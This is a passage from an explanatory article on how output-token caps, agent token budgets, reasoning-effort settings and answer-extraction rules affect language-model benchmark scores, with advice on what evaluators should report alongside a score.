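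Splitting the answer up removes the output limit, but the model still has to get every move right. If it gets each move right 99% of the time, it completes 7 disks in 28% of attempts, 8 disks in 8% and 10 disks almost never. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested a variant of the puzzle and found that the collapse is consistent with small random errors adding up, without any sudden failure of reasoning. Changing the cap can't settle whether such errors count as a limit on reasoning, because that depends on how the limit is defined.

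### Token budgets for agents

Recent evaluations of agents set a budget for all the tokens used in one attempt, which may include many separate outputs. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that success on cybersecurity tasks rose steadily with this budget. About 8% of the tasks took agents at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million improved performance by about 25%.

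AISI reports that each doubling of the token budget in these tests added roughly the same number of percentage points to a model's score, though some models gained more than others. Which of two models scores higher can therefore depend on the budget. When AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview in simulated networks with 100 million tokens per attempt, performance was still rising at the limit, so the result is a lower bound on what the model can do.

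Evaluators may also set a low budget deliberately. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens when it estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. It says this understates what the models can do, but without the limit they would succeed too often for the estimate to work. The fixed limit also makes models easier to compare.

### What to report with a score

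Developers now often publish several scores for one model. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models have five or six reasoning-effort settings each, with benchmark results for most of them. An effort setting changes how much a model tends to write, whereas a cap only cuts off the output. Readers need both the setting and the cap to know how much reasoning the tester asked for and whether outputs had room to finish.

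The maximum output length differs between models, so describing a cap as "the maximum allowed" does not tell readers what it was. *Lost in Context* used the largest output limit each provider offered at the time, which was 64,000 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 128,000 for OpenAI's o4-mini.

Every report should give the cap, the truncation rate, the scoring rule and, where possible, the accuracy at a larger cap. The reason for the cap determines how to choose it and how to read these figures.

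| Reason for the cap | How to choose it | How to treat truncated outputs | What a larger cap shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| To match use | The limit users will face | As failures, unless users can ask for the rest | What users would gain from a higher limit |
| To compare at equal cost | The same spending for each model | As failures within the budget | Whether the ranking depends on the budget |
| To save money | High enough that few outputs reach it | As unknown, with bounds on accuracy | How far the cheap test understates ability |

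Models tested under the same cap may not use the same amount of computation. They divide text into tokens differently, as the Tower of Hanoi figures show, and a model that usually stops early may use far fewer tokens than its cap allows. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lowered a small Qwen model's cap from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048. Its average accuracy fell from 62.4% to 31.9%, with 93.3% of outputs truncated. Versions trained to be brief scored 61.0% and 62.3% with outputs averaging about 2,000 tokens. The paper treats this average as the same output budget as the 2,048-token cap, but some of these outputs were probably longer, and the cap would have cut them off too.

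When a cap's only purpose is to save money, Verma suggests raising it on a separate sample of problems until truncation is near zero and the score stops improving. In *Reasoning Cache*, for example, 99.17% of the base model's outputs finished within the 16,000-token cap. Chaudhry's results show that a cap chosen this way needs to be checked again after training.

The scoring rule also affects the score, so it needs as much care as the cap. Verma applied three rules for finding the final answer to one fixed set of Qwen3-8B outputs, generated with a cap of 512 tokens. The scores ranged from 54.6% to 90.4%, although only 3% of the outputs in the test at that cap were truncated. A low score with little truncation is therefore a reason to check how the program extracts answers before raising the cap.
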